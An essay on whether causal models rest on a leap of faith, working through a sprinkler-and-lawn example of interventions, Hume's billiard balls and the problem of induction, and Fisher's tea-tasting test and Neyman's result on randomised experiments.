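# Whether causal models rest on a leap of faith, and how experiments justify reasoning about interventions

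## What a causal model says that data do not

A causal model is a mathematical description of a system that people use to work out what would happen if someone acted on it. A doctor may want to know whether a drug would lower a patient's blood pressure, or a school board whether smaller classes would raise test scores. Records of who took the drug or sat in a small class do not settle such questions, because those people may already have differed from the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces causal inference, the study of how to settle these questions, to the statistics of the 1920s and especially to the American biologist Sewall Wright. Computer scientists, economists, epidemiologists and philosophers have since added to it.

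A causal model therefore includes claims that no record of past observations contains, which raises the question of what justifies them. They might be claims that experiments can test, assumptions of the kind that all reasoning from experience needs, or articles of faith. A small example shows where they enter the model.

### One lawn and its graphs

A lawn has a sprinkler that is on 30% of the time. The grass is always green when the sprinkler is on and green 30% of the time when it is off. Multiplying these probabilities gives the joint distribution, the probability of each combination of sprinkler state and grass color.

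| | Grass green | Grass not green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler on | 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.30 × 0 = 0 | 0.30 |
| Sprinkler off | 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1 |

So the probability that the grass is green, P(green), is 0.51. A neighbour who sees that the grass is green can also infer how likely it is that the sprinkler is on. The probability that it is on given that the grass is green, P(on | green), is 0.30 / 0.51, or about 0.59. Statisticians call the table an observational distribution because nobody interferes with the garden.

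A causal model adds a graph to the table. Each variable is a node, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and a rule specifies how each variable depends on its direct causes. The graph is called a directed acyclic graph because following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The natural graph here is sprinkler → grass. The rule for the sprinkler is "on with probability 0.30", and the rule for the grass is "green with probability 1 if the sprinkler is on and 0.30 if it is off". Multiplying the two rules, P(sprinkler) × P(grass | sprinkler), gives the table above.

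If we reverse the arrow, so that the graph is grass → sprinkler, the grass is green with probability 0.51, and switching the sprinkler on or off does not change that. The sprinkler is on with probability 0.59 when the grass is green, and never on otherwise. Multiplying again gives the same table as before: 0.51 × 0.59 = 0.30 for "on and green", 0.51 × 0.41 = 0.21 for "off and green", and 0.49 for "off and not green". A garden could work this way if a sensor turned the sprinkler on most of the time when it detected green grass.

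The direction of the arrow thus makes no difference to the probabilities. In *What Is a Causal Graph?*, Dawid (2024) compares the arrows of a purely probabilistic graph to the construction lines in an architect's plan, which help with the drawing but correspond to nothing in the finished house. Dawid calls the error of reading them as causes reification, which means mistaking a feature of the graph for a feature of the world. A graph can have a causal meaning, but someone has to supply it separately.

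### Seeing and doing

That meaning comes from interventions. An intervention replaces the rule that sets one variable in a model and leaves the other rules unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X = x), which means setting X to the value x rather than observing that X equals x.

The intervention do(sprinkler on) replaces the sprinkler's rule with "always on". In the graph sprinkler → grass, the old rule was "on with probability 0.30". The grass's rule is unchanged, so the grass is certain to be green. In the graph grass → sprinkler, the intervention removes the only rule that involves both variables. The grass keeps its own rule and is green with probability 0.51, as before.

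Someone might try to carry out do(grass green) with green dye. If the sprinkler affects the grass (sprinkler → grass), dyeing the grass leaves the probability that the sprinkler is on at 0.30, even though seeing green grass raises it to 0.59. If the grass affects the sprinkler, dyeing the grass also raises the probability to 0.59.

The third possibility causes the most trouble in practice. Suppose that a gardener comes 30% of the time, and on each visit turns on the sprinkler and sprays the lawn with green dye. When the gardener is away, the sprinkler is off and the grass is green 30% of the time for other reasons. This produces the same table again, but the water does not affect the colour, so there is no arrow between sprinkler and grass in either direction. The gardener is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome that can make them correlate even if neither causes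 the other.

| Graph | P(green) under do(sprinkler on) | P(on) under do(grass green) |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler → grass | 1 | 0.30 |
| Grass → sprinkler | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Sprinkler ← gardener → grass | 0.51 | 0.30 |

A longer record could not distinguish these graphs if it covered only the sprinkler and the grass, and a mathematical proof shows that the same problem arises far beyond this example. But the rows of the table all differ, so someone who turned the tap at random for a month, and then dyed the lawn at random for a month, could tell the three graphs apart. In this sense, experiments can test what a causal model adds to the data, provided that the action in the garden really is the intervention in the model. That link often goes unstated, according to Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*

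### Whether the data might favour one graph after all

Two causal models can fit the same data equally well and still give different predictions about an intervention. *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal*, an essay on a forum about reasoning, gives the example of a table of 140,000 days, with entries for rain, a sprinkler, wet pavement and slippery pavement. A textbook procedure turns the table into a graph, taking the variables in whatever order the user chooses. Starting from "wet" gives a graph in which wet pavement causes rain, while starting from "rain" gives one in which rain wets the pavement. Both graphs put the probability of rain at 1/4. Their predictions differ only if someone intervenes, for example by covering the pavement with a tarpaulin to keep it dry. The chance of rain then stays at 1/4 in the graph where rain wets the pavement, but falls sharply in the other.

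One reader of the essay objected that the data do favour the sensible graph, because it needs eight numbers to describe the table while its rival needs nine, and simpler models deserve more credence even before anyone intervenes. Another reader replied that if the variables are renamed camping, swimming, s'mores and tired, the same probabilities are just as plausible, but the nine-number graph is now the true one, so simplicity favours the wrong graph. This reply seems right. Preferring simpler models may be sensible, but it relies on a further assumption about how the world tends to be, which the table does not contain. Simplicity also would not help with the lawn, because sprinkler → grass and grass → sprinkler need three numbers each.

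Data on more variables can help us choose between causal graphs more than a preference for simplicity does. Suppose the records showed that rain and the sprinkler each correlate with green grass but not with each other. The graph rain → grass ← sprinkler fits that pattern. A graph in which the grass causes both does not easily fit it, since a common cause would normally make rain and the sprinkler correlate. Ruling out that second graph requires an assumption called faithfulness, which is that every independence in the data comes from the graph and none comes from influences that happen to cancel. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, explain why this assumption is less safe than it looks. For a given graph, exact cancellation has probability zero, but faithful distributions can be arbitrarily close to unfaithful ones, and a finite sample may not distinguish them.

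### What connects the two kinds of distribution

The conditions under which data arise are called a regime. In the garden, three regimes matter for the sprinkler: someone turns it on, someone turns it off, or nobody interferes. The probabilities under an intervention are called an interventional distribution. Researchers usually have data from the regime without interference and want to know about the other two. Dawid writes that there is "no logically necessary connexion between the distributions under different regimes", so anyone who uses data from one regime to draw conclusions about another has to assume a connection and justify it.

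The simplest such assumption appears in Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*. It is that the outcome depends on which treatment a unit received and not on how the unit came to receive it. For the lawn, this means that the grass is green just as often when someone forces the sprinkler on as when observers merely find it on:

P(green | on) = P(green | do(on)).

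In the graph sprinkler → grass, both sides equal 1, so the assumption holds. In the other two graphs, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.51, so it fails. Dawid thinks that the assumption will rarely be justifiable as it stands, and that much of causal inference is finding weaker versions that can be justified. In an example from Wang and colleagues, education and motivation affect both who enrols in a job-training programme and who finds work, so researchers would compare only people with similar education and motivation.

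Even the definition of an intervention assumes that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. This assumption is called modularity, and it can fail. A person who crosses the lawn to reach the tap may trample the grass, and then the old rule for the grass no longer applies. Wang and colleagues give a medical example, in which a treatment changes the patient's behaviour or how the patient reports the outcome.

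The causal Markov condition links the arrows to the probabilities. Given its direct causes, a variable is statistically independent of everything it does not affect. Suppose a stone path beside the lawn is wet 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on and 20% of the time when it is off. The path and the grass are then correlated, although neither affects the other. The grass is green 76% of the time when the path is wet and 34% of the time when it is dry. If the sprinkler is the only cause they share, the correlation disappears when we consider only the times when the sprinkler is off, because the grass is then green 30% of the time whether the path is wet or dry.

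Rain also wets paths and greens lawns, so the two would still go together with the sprinkler off, and a graph without rain would violate the condition. People who draw causal graphs therefore require the graph to include every common cause of any two of its variables, whether or not anyone has measured it. This leaves open how they could know that they have met the requirement, and Dawid remarks that one might question why such conditions should hold at all.

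Many statisticians put the same questions in terms of potential outcomes, which are the results one unit would have under each treatment. For a particular lawn on Tuesday, these could be its colour with the sprinkler on and its colour with the sprinkler off. Nobody can observe both for the same unit, so researchers usually estimate the average difference across many units instead.

### Three meanings of "leap of faith"

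*Causal Inference* (2025), APTS's lecture notes for graduate students of statistics, defines a causal effect as a contrast between the outcomes of different experiments that someone might perform, and leaves further questions to philosophers. For working purposes, that definition can be enough. But calling a causal conclusion a leap of faith could mean any of three different things, and each needs a different answer.

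The phrase "leap of faith" may refer to a *substantive assumption*, a claim about a particular system that could be false and that some evidence could count against. An example is "No gardener both runs the sprinkler and dyes the lawn." The data in the table don't establish this claim, so a person who relies on it without checking takes a risk, but they could check it by watching the garden or testing the lawn for dye. Calling this faith seems an exaggeration unless the person refuses to check.

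A "leap of faith" may also mean an *inductive commitment*, a rule for reasoning beyond the data that data can support only if the rule is already in use. One example is the assumption that the lawn will behave next month as it did last month. *The Problem of Induction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents the difficulty as a dilemma. The principle behind such predictions cannot be proved deductively, because it could have been false, and appealing to its past success assumes the principle itself. Causal models need commitments of this kind, but so does a plain table of probabilities. A finite record shows only how often the grass *was* green, while "P(green) = 0.51" is also a claim about unrecorded days. Rejecting causal models on this ground alone would therefore require rejecting weather forecasts as well.

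Finally, the accusation of faith is correct for a *belief held with no reason for it*. The narrator of the pavement essay would have held such a belief if the narrator had concluded that wet pavements cause rain only because the procedure happened to start with "wet".

These can be hard to tell apart in practice. A test of a substantive assumption relies on inductive commitments of its own, because a month of turning the tap at random bears on next month only if the garden goes on working in the same way. And an assumption that looks like a precondition of all science may turn out to be a claim about particular systems, which an experiment can put in doubt. Eight assumptions do much of the work in causal reasoning, and each has at least one case that isolates it:

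- The past guides the future (Hume's billiard balls).
- The assignment of treatments is independent of the outcomes that units would show anyway (Fisher's tea-tasting test, and a trial of prayer).
- No hidden common cause produces the correlation (smoking and lung cancer).
- Observation and experiment agree about the same treatment (hormone therapy and heart disease).
- An action is the intervention that people take it for (cholesterol and heart disease).
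- A result from one place carries to a new one (smaller school classes).
- Mechanisms are separable, so that one can change while the others stay as they were (the causal chambers, laboratory machines whose causes are known).
- Correlations have causal explanations (Bell tests, which are experiments in quantum physics).

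## Hume's billiard balls: whether experience can show that one event produces another

The Scottish philosopher David Hume used a collision between two billiard balls to ask what people observe when one thing causes another. He concluded that nobody ever observes a cause producing its effect, only one event following another. He also concluded that no reasoning supports the step from what has happened so far to what will happen next. These conclusions bear on causal models in very different ways, though they are easy to confuse.

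### What a spectator sees

In *An Abstract of a Book lately Published*, a summary of his own *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume examines what we observe when one billiard ball strikes another. The balls touch before the second one moves, with no pause between the blow and the motion. The first ball's motion comes before the second's, and repeating the trial with similar balls gives the same result. Hume calls these circumstances contiguity, priority and constant conjunction, and beyond them, he writes, "I can find nothing farther".

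Hume could not find a *necessary connexion*, something in the first ball that makes the second one move. In *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, a chapter of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he argues that if people could see such a power, they could predict the result of a collision without ever having watched one, which a newcomer to the world could not do. In another chapter, *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, he points out that both balls might stop dead, or the first might bounce straight back, and neither outcome involves a contradiction.

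Unlike the newcomer, someone who knows that momentum and energy are conserved can deduce what the balls will do, but people learned those conservation laws from experiments. Suppose that the balls have equal mass, collide head-on and lose no energy. The first ball arrives with velocity u while the second is at rest, and afterwards they have velocities v₁ and v₂. Conservation of momentum requires v₁ + v₂ = u, and conservation of energy requires v₁² + v₂² = u². Squaring the first equation and subtracting the second leaves 2v₁v₂ = 0, so one of the balls must be at rest after the collision. The first cannot pass through the second, so the first stops and the second leaves with velocity u. This proof depends on the conservation laws, and Hume made the same point about the mechanics of his day. Geometry helps people apply a law of motion, but "the discovery of the law itself is owing merely to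 experience".

Seeing more collisions does not reveal the missing connection either. In the *Treatise* chapter *Of the idea of necessary connexion*, Hume argues that today's collision is entirely separate from one that happened a year ago, so repetition adds nothing to the balls. But it does lead the spectator to expect the second ball to move as soon as the first approaches. Hume concludes that the idea of necessity comes from this felt expectation, which people then project onto the balls. He anticipates the objection that causes would still operate if there were no minds. He replies that events do follow one another regularly whether or not anyone is there to observe them, and that only the necessity depends on us. He also allows that objects may have qualities that nobody knows about.

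Followers of Nicolas Malebranche held that God moves the second ball each time the first one touches it. Hume thought that anyone who had reasoned that far had "got into fairy land". Yet no experiment could distinguish this theory from the view that the first ball pushes the second, because the balls would behave identically however anyone struck, blocked or replaced them. Insisting that a hidden tie, rather than God, joins the two events is therefore close to an article of faith. But people can use a causal model without deciding between the two views.

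### Why regular succession is not enough

In the *Enquiry*, Hume defines a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. He then restates this "in other words" as the claim that if the first object had not existed, the second would not have existed either. The restatement concerns what would have happened otherwise, while the first definition describes what has regularly followed what. On the lawn with the dyeing gardener, the sprinkler fits the first definition because green grass follows it every time. But if someone had blocked the hose on one of those days, the dye would have made the grass green anyway, so the sprinkler does not fit the restatement.

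Hume's practical advice is better than his definition. His *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects* gives eight rules, one of which is that if two similar objects have different effects, a difference between them must be responsible. He also tells investigators to remove whatever is superfluous and to run new experiments to find out whether each circumstance of the first experiment was essential. In the lawn example, following this advice would mean turning on the tap while the gardener was away.

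Hume accepted that one careful experiment can be enough to identify a cause. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought this was possible because the experimenter also relies on a broader principle, supported by "millions" of earlier experiments, that like objects in like circumstances always have like effects. But his own argument about induction calls that principle into question.

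### From past collisions to the next one

To explain his argument about induction, Hume imagines Adam, newly created with perfect powers of reasoning and no experience. Adam would have to watch several collisions before he expected the second ball to move, and Hume asks what would justify that expectation. The inference works only if the course of nature stays the same, so Adam needs some reason to think it will.

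Hume recognises two kinds of reasoning, and neither can show that the future will resemble the past. Demonstrative reasoning would have to show that a change in the course of nature is a contradiction, yet Hume can imagine, without contradiction, something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or burns like fire. Probable reasoning starts from experience and already assumes this resemblance, so using it here would be circular.

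Hume argues that Adam can't justify his expectation about the next collision by saying that past collisions revealed a power in the ball, which will act again. In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, he grants for the sake of argument that each collision did reveal a power, but only one that this ball had at that moment. To conclude that the ball still has it, or that another ball that looks the same has it, Adam must assume that things that look alike go on behaving alike, which is the assumption he needed to justify in the first place.

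Hume still expected billiard balls to move when struck. He writes, "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point". He attributes the expectation to custom and objects only that custom is not an argument for it.

The argument about induction counts against all prediction, with or without a causal model. A forecaster assumes that the garden will go on as before if nobody interferes, and a causal modeller also assumes that it will go on responding to the tap as before. Both assumptions extend past patterns to the future, so someone who accepts the first has no obvious reason to reject the second.

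Hume's argument about necessary connexion applies to causal claims in particular, since a table of frequencies contains no claim that one thing produces another. The argument succeeds against anyone who reads the arrow from sprinkler to grass as a tie that we can perceive. It is much weaker if the arrow means that the grass turns green when someone turns the sprinkler on, because that is also a regularity, and anyone with access to the tap can look for it.

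### Attempts to answer Hume

Immanuel Kant thought that people could not derive causal order from experience because they could not experience an objective world without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Causality* (2008) illustrates this with his example of a body that grows warm in the sun. "When the sun shines on it long enough, it becomes warm" describes only the sequence of someone's perceptions, whereas "The sun warms it" is meant to hold for everyone at all times. Kant argues that a judgement can have that status only if people treat the connection as a necessary rule. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he makes a similar argument about time. A person looking over a house can see the roof or the cellar first, but a person watching a ship drift downstream has to see it upstream first. Kant says that to regard that order as a fact about the ship, one must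 think of the later event as following from something earlier by a rule.

Lambeth, in *An Objection to Kant's Second Analogy*, replies that the concept of a logical condition is enough to put perceptions in an objective order, without the idea that one thing caused the next. Even if Kant is right, it is unclear how much he has shown. Lewis White Beck, as cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Kant and Hume on Causality*, separates the principle that every event has some cause from the principle that the same cause always has the same effect. Hume doubted both, and Beck thinks Kant meant to defend only the first. Michael Friedman, as Vatansever (2018) explains, thinks Kant also meant to solve the problem of induction. Neither reading would help someone choose a graph for the lawn, because both principles could hold whether the water, a sensor or the gardener explained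 the pattern.

John Stuart Mill, by contrast, argued in *A System of Logic* (1843) that people learn the law of universal causation from experience. The law states that every event has a cause which it invariably follows. Counting cases is a poor way to establish a narrow generalisation such as "all swans are white", because the colour of swans may vary between regions. But the causal law has held in every subject studied so far, so Mill thought that counting cases was a safe way to establish it, at least for the observable part of the universe. The law then supports narrower conclusions. If every event has a cause, and an experimenter has eliminated all the candidates but one, the remaining one must be the cause.

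Mill's argument seems circular, since counting cases supports the law only if nature is uniform. A defender can reply that the law is not among the premises. The argument only uses a rule of inference to conclude that the rule is reliable, and the twentieth-century philosopher Max Black argued that this sort of self-support is legitimate. But a bad rule can support itself in the same way. If people always expect the opposite of what has happened so far, their predictions keep failing, and by their own rule this is an excellent reason to think the next one will succeed. John Maynard Keynes, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judged that Mill never appreciated the full force of Hume's attack. That seems fair, because Mill explains how a well-tested general principle can strengthen the conclusion of a small experiment but not why anyone should trust the first induction.

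Hans Reichenbach argued that induction will work if any method does, but gave up on showing that it will work. Let fₙ be the fraction of the first n days on which the grass was green, and suppose that this fraction settles down to some limit p. By the definition of a limit, for any positive margin ε, there is a day after which fₙ always stays within ε of p. So a person who keeps using the fraction observed so far as their guess for p will eventually be as close to p as they like. If the fraction has no limit, no method can find one. The lecture notes *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction* include a related argument, which Peter Lipton presented without endorsing, that if some other method worked, such as consulting a fortune-teller, a person using induction would notice its success and adopt it.

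The main objection, also raised in the notes, is that "eventually" may be far too late. Another problem is that many rules share the guarantee. Always guessing fₙ + 1/n leads to the same limit, but after ten days with five green ones it gives 0.6 where Reichenbach's rule gives 0.5. Reichenbach preferred his own rule because it was simpler, which is a reason of convenience. The rule is also limited for causal models because it finds frequencies, and the three versions of the lawn all have the same frequencies until someone interferes. It can find the frequency under dyeing only after someone starts dyeing the grass and keeps a separate record.

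Peter Strawson, in *Introduction to Logical Theory* (1952), argued that it makes no sense to ask for a justification of induction as a whole. One can ask whether a particular act is legal, but not whether the law itself is legal, because there is no further law to judge it by. In the same way, one can ask whether a particular belief is reasonable by asking whether the evidence supports it, but one cannot ask whether basing beliefs on evidence is reasonable, because that is part of what "reasonable" means. Wesley Salmon objected that a community that settled everything by gazing into crystals could defend its practice in the same way, and we would still want to know why our standards are more likely than theirs to lead to the truth.

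Strawson offered an answer to part of the problem of induction. He distinguished the claim that induction is reasonable, which he thought true by definition, from the claim that it will keep succeeding, which is about the world and could be false. The second claim worried Hume, and Strawson did not prove it.

### Whether pushing the ball tells us more

Hume argued that people don't perceive power in their own actions any more than in a collision they watch, even though a player who pushes a ball may seem to feel it directly. People can move their fingers but not their liver, and they know this only from experience. A man whose leg has just become paralysed may feel as much in command of it as a healthy person does when he tries to move it, but the leg stays still. We also know from anatomy that the will acts on muscles and nerves before it moves a limb, and most people are unaware of those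 steps. Hume admitted that the effort of pushing against resistance contributes to the everyday idea of force, but he argued that nobody could tell from the effort alone what would follow it.

The paralysed man is a convincing example, but moving a ball can still provide evidence that watching does not. Suppose hidden magnets steer both balls, so that the first rolls up and stops just as the second rolls away. A spectator could watch for a year and see only contiguity, priority and constant conjunction. A player who lifted the first ball off the table would see the second roll away anyway. The player learns this from the second ball's motion, not from any feeling in the arm, and a friend standing nearby would learn just as much. Acting helps because the player's hand, rather than the magnets, now determines where the first ball is.

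This advantage depends on how the player chooses when to act. A player who pushes whenever the table hums may be pushing just when the magnets are about to move the second ball. This can happen even when the player feels free to choose, because people do not always notice the cues they respond to.

### Whether there is any causal structure to believe in

Some philosophers would say there is no leap of faith because the world contains no causal structure to have faith in. Bertrand Russell, in *On the Notion of Cause* (1913), called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age". He argued that advanced physics uses equations that relate one state of a system to another without marking either as the cause. For example, the billiard balls' later velocities determine the earlier ones just as well as the earlier determine the later, and a film of the collision run backwards would obey the same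 laws. Russell also saw a problem with "same cause, same effect". A short description of the cause leaves room for something to interfere, such as a hand that catches the ball, but a description that covers everything that might interfere is so detailed that the same cause will probably never occur twice.

Nancy Cartwright replied in 1979 with the example of a life insurance company whose customers lived longer on average than other insured people, although buying the policy did not make them live longer. She argued that we need causal laws to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones, and that laws of association cannot do this. A follower of Russell can accept the distinction but deny that it belongs to fundamental physics, as it may matter only to creatures who have to choose what to do.

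Huw Price and Peter Menzies developed that idea into the view that one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. Earthquakes are a difficult case for this view because continental plates cause them and no agent can move a plate. Menzies and Price answered that earthquakes resemble situations that people can manipulate, such as a laboratory model of a fault. But the model has to resemble the fault in the features that matter causally, so their answer seems to rely on the notion of causation that they wanted to explain. James Woodward avoids this problem by keeping the idea of intervention but dropping the agent. Price's view is more persuasive as an account of why people came to think in causal terms.

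Shan, Taylor and Williamson (2023), in *Epistemic causality and its application to the social and cognitive sciences*, explain causation in terms of rational belief. On their theory, A causes B if every optimal method of forming causal beliefs would establish that it does, given all the particular facts about the past, present and future. An optimal method best achieves aims such as reliability and simplicity, and a reliable method produces beliefs that help people predict, explain and control events. If the optimal methods disagree, there is no fact about whether A causes B.

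This seems to get the order of explanation wrong. The belief that the sprinkler makes the grass green is useful for control because the grass does turn green when someone turns the sprinkler on, regardless of what anyone ought to believe. Shan and colleagues would answer that every theory needs causal beliefs and methods for forming them, so a further causal relation "out there" is superfluous. They deny that the same reasoning would turn tables and chairs into facts about belief, because treating furniture as part of the world is simple and works well, while other theories of causation keep running into counterexamples. This reply has some force against theories of hidden powers, but less against the plain claim that turning on the sprinkler makes the grass green.

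Pragmatists propose, more modestly, to treat causal concepts as tools. Dong, in *The Ontology of Causation*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Questions *within* a framework, such as whether there is a desk in the room, have true or false answers that people can find by looking. Whether to adopt the framework of ordinary objects is a practical question about what serves our purposes. Similarly, Dong thinks that accepting causation means accepting a way of talking and reasoning that has proved fruitful, without making any claim about an external reality behind it.

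A realist will object that if science cannot state its truths without causal notions, this is evidence that causation is real. Dong replies that the objection assumes what it needs to prove, that claims about a reality independent of any framework can be true or false. That may be right, but it does not explain why the causal framework works so well, and Dong says only that the relation between our concepts and the world is intricate. Either way, someone who adopts the causal framework for practical reasons is not free to pick whichever graph of the lawn they like. They still have to find out whether the water turns the grass green, and they can be wrong.

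## Fisher's tea-tasting test: what random assignment justifies

The player who pushed the billiard ball whenever the table hummed could have avoided being misled if he or she had shuffled a pack of cards and pushed only when a red card came up. The British statistician Ronald Fisher made this kind of random assignment a basic part of experimental design in *The Design of Experiments* (1935). His best-known example, reprinted as *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956), is about a lady who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first.

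### Eight cups

Fisher proposes to prepare eight cups, four with the milk poured first and four with the tea poured first, and to serve them in random order. The lady knows there are four of each and has to pick out the milk-first cups. The order must come from cards, dice or a published table of random numbers, not from anyone's choice.

There are 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways to pick four cups one after another. Each set of four can be picked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so there are 1,680 / 24 = 70 possible sets. Only one is correct, so someone who cannot taste the difference has a 1 in 70 chance of a perfect score. To get exactly three right, she must pick three of the four milk-first cups, which she can do in 4 ways, and one of the four tea-first cups, also in 4 ways.

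| Milk-first cups correctly picked | Number of sets | Chance by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 16 | 22.9% |
| 2 | 36 | 51.4% |
| 1 | 16 | 22.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.4% |

Experimenters usually disregard results that chance would produce at least 5% of the time. A guesser gets three or more right 24% of the time, so a single mistake would leave the lady's claim unsupported. With twelve cups, she could make one mistake and still support her claim, because a guesser does at least that well in only 37 of 924 cases, or 4%. Fisher adds that even a perfect score would not settle the matter, since one-in-70 events do happen. In his view, people have demonstrated a phenomenon when they know how to run an experiment that will rarely fail to give a significant result.

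### Where the 1 in 70 comes from

The calculation is wrong if the milk-first cups also differ from the others in some other way. Fisher imagines that the milk-first cups all contain sugar and the tea-first cups contain none. Anyone could then sort the cups into two groups and would only have to guess which group was which, so the chance of a perfect score would be 35 in 70.

An experimenter cannot make the cups identical in everything but the order of pouring. The cups vary in thickness, the amounts of milk are never quite equal, and the tea gets stronger and cooler as it stands. With enough effort, the experimenter can reduce any one of these differences, but there are always others.

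Randomising deals with all of them at once. Suppose that the lady cannot taste the order of pouring, and that the thickness of the cups, the temperature and so on make her certain to pick cups 1, 2, 5 and 8. If a shuffle determines which four cups get the milk first, the chance that it selects those four is exactly 1 in 70. If her choice is not certain, let p(S) be the probability that she picks set S. Her chance of a perfect score is then the sum of p(S) × 1/70 over all 70 sets, which is still 1/70 because the p(S) add up to 1. Because this probability comes from the shuffle, we can calculate it without a theory of tea or of the lady's palate.

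*The Design of Experiments* is right to treat the physical act of randomising as the basis of the test. Baetu, in *Causal Inference in Biomedical Research*, objects that a statistical test does not require physical randomisation, because a researcher can divide a list of results into groups on paper in every possible way. The arithmetic can be done that way, but if the experimenter had chosen to pour milk first into four cups that already held sugar, it would still give 1 in 70 when the real chance was 1 in 2.

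The same method works for medicine. *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) states the hypothesis that Fisher tested in terms of potential outcomes:

Yᵢ(1) = Yᵢ(0) for every unit i.

Here Yᵢ(1) is unit i's outcome with the treatment and Yᵢ(0) is its outcome without it. If the hypothesis is true, every patient would have had the same outcome in the other group, so researchers can reshuffle the labels "treated" and "untreated" and know exactly what results they would have seen. In an example from Baetu, one of ten treated patients dies and two of ten patients on a placebo die. Reshuffling gives a difference at least this favourable to the treatment about half the time, so the trial is inconclusive. With a hundred patients in each group and the same death rates, reshuffling gives such a difference only about 3% of the time.

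### Neyman's result about averages

Rejecting Fisher's hypothesis shows that the treatment made a difference to someone, but not how large a difference it makes on average. Jerzy Neyman had worked on that question in Poland in 1923, in a paper published in English as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. He imagined an urn for each variety of a crop, with one ball for each plot in a field. Each ball is labelled with the yield that the variety would give on that plot. Drawing a ball from one urn removes the balls for the same plot from the other urns, because a plot can grow only one variety. Neyman showed that the expected difference between the averages of the balls drawn equals the true average difference between the varieties.

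A field of four plots is small enough to check this by hand. Suppose a farmer can fertilise two of them, and the yields of the four plots would be as follows.

| Plot | Yield without fertiliser | Yield with fertiliser | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| B | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| C | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| D | 8 | 12 | +4 |
| Average | 5 | 7 | +2 |

The farmer sees only one yield from each plot, not the whole table. There are six ways to choose two plots, and each gives an estimate of the effect.

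| Fertilised plots | Their average yield | Average yield of the other two | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| A, C | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| A, D | 9 | 5 | +4 |
| B, C | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B, D | 7 | 4 | +3 |
| C, D | 10 | 3 | +7 |

The estimates add up to 12, so their average is 2, which is the true average effect. The average is correct because each plot gets fertiliser in three of the six cases and goes without in the other three, so every yield in the first table counts equally. A farmer who always fertilised the most fertile plots, C and D, would estimate an effect of +7 every time, and repeating the experiment would not correct the error.

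Statisticians call an estimate unbiased if it is right on average in this sense. An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong on a given occasion. None of the six estimates is 2, and one of them suggests that the fertiliser does harm. The farmer also needs to know how widely the estimates vary, but this depends on the correlation between a plot's yields with and without fertiliser, and the farmer can observe only one of them on each plot. Neyman recommended assuming a perfect correlation, which tends to overstate the error. For these four plots, this assumption would give a standard deviation of 3.4, while the true figure is 3.2.

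The average also does not show that the fertiliser lowers the yield on plot B. Cartwright (2009), in *What are randomised controlled trials good for?*, gives the example of antidepressants that did well in trials, although doctors believe they help some teenagers and harm others.

### What the argument assumes

Both arguments assume that *the chance device shares no cause with the outcome*. A farmer who reshuffles the cards whenever the poor plots come up violates this assumption, because the quality of the soil then affects both the assignment and the yield. The farmer can come close to guaranteeing the assumption by using random numbers printed years ago and asking someone who has never seen the field to read them out. Some remote event could still conceivably have influenced both the numbers and the soil, a possibility that matters in the discussion of Bell tests.

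Another assumption is that *the assignment affects the outcome only through the treatment*. Shuffling the cups deals with sugar that was already in some of them, but not with a servant who adds sugar whenever the milk goes in first, because the shuffle then also determines which cups get sugar. The same problem would arise if whoever served the tea knew the order and hinted at it by smiling.

*The origin of randomization* describes a nineteenth-century telepathy experiment in which the French physician Charles Richet had one person draw a playing card at random and concentrate on it while another guessed its suit. The guesser was right 789 times in 2,927 trials, against about 732 expected by chance, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1.5% of the time. Because the cards were drawn at random, a fondness for guessing hearts could not explain the score. But the result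 could not distinguish telepathy from other ways of learning the suit, such as glimpsing the card in a window.

Blinding, or keeping people from knowing who received which treatment, protects against part of this problem. Cartwright says that a medical trial should blind the patients, their doctors, those who judge recovery, and those who record or analyse the data. A placebo, a dummy treatment that looks like the real one, helps keep the patients from finding out. In the tea test, the person who serves the cups should not be the one who poured them.

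Cartwright (2021), in *Rigour versus the need for evidential diversity*, explains what blinding leaves out. She writes the outcome of unit u as

y(u) = β(u)x(u) + w(u),

where x(u) is 1 with the treatment and 0 without it, β(u) is the effect of the treatment on that unit, and w(u) is the contribution of everything else. On the farm, w is the yield without fertiliser and β is the last column of the first table. The difference between the two groups' expected outcomes equals the average of β if the expected values of w and β are the same in both groups. Random assignment makes them the same at the moment of assignment, but something may change them later. If all the treated patients happen to be in one ward and an infection breaks out there, w changes for that group even if nobody knows who received the drug. Researchers can reduce this risk by mixing the groups together and watching for such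 events, but they cannot rule out every possibility in advance.

Neyman's result also requires that *one unit's treatment does not affect another's outcome*. Suppose fertiliser washes downhill and raises the yield of every unfertilised plot by 1. All six estimates then fall by 1, so their average is 1 instead of 2. Blinding does not prevent this, but wide strips of bare ground between the plots might.

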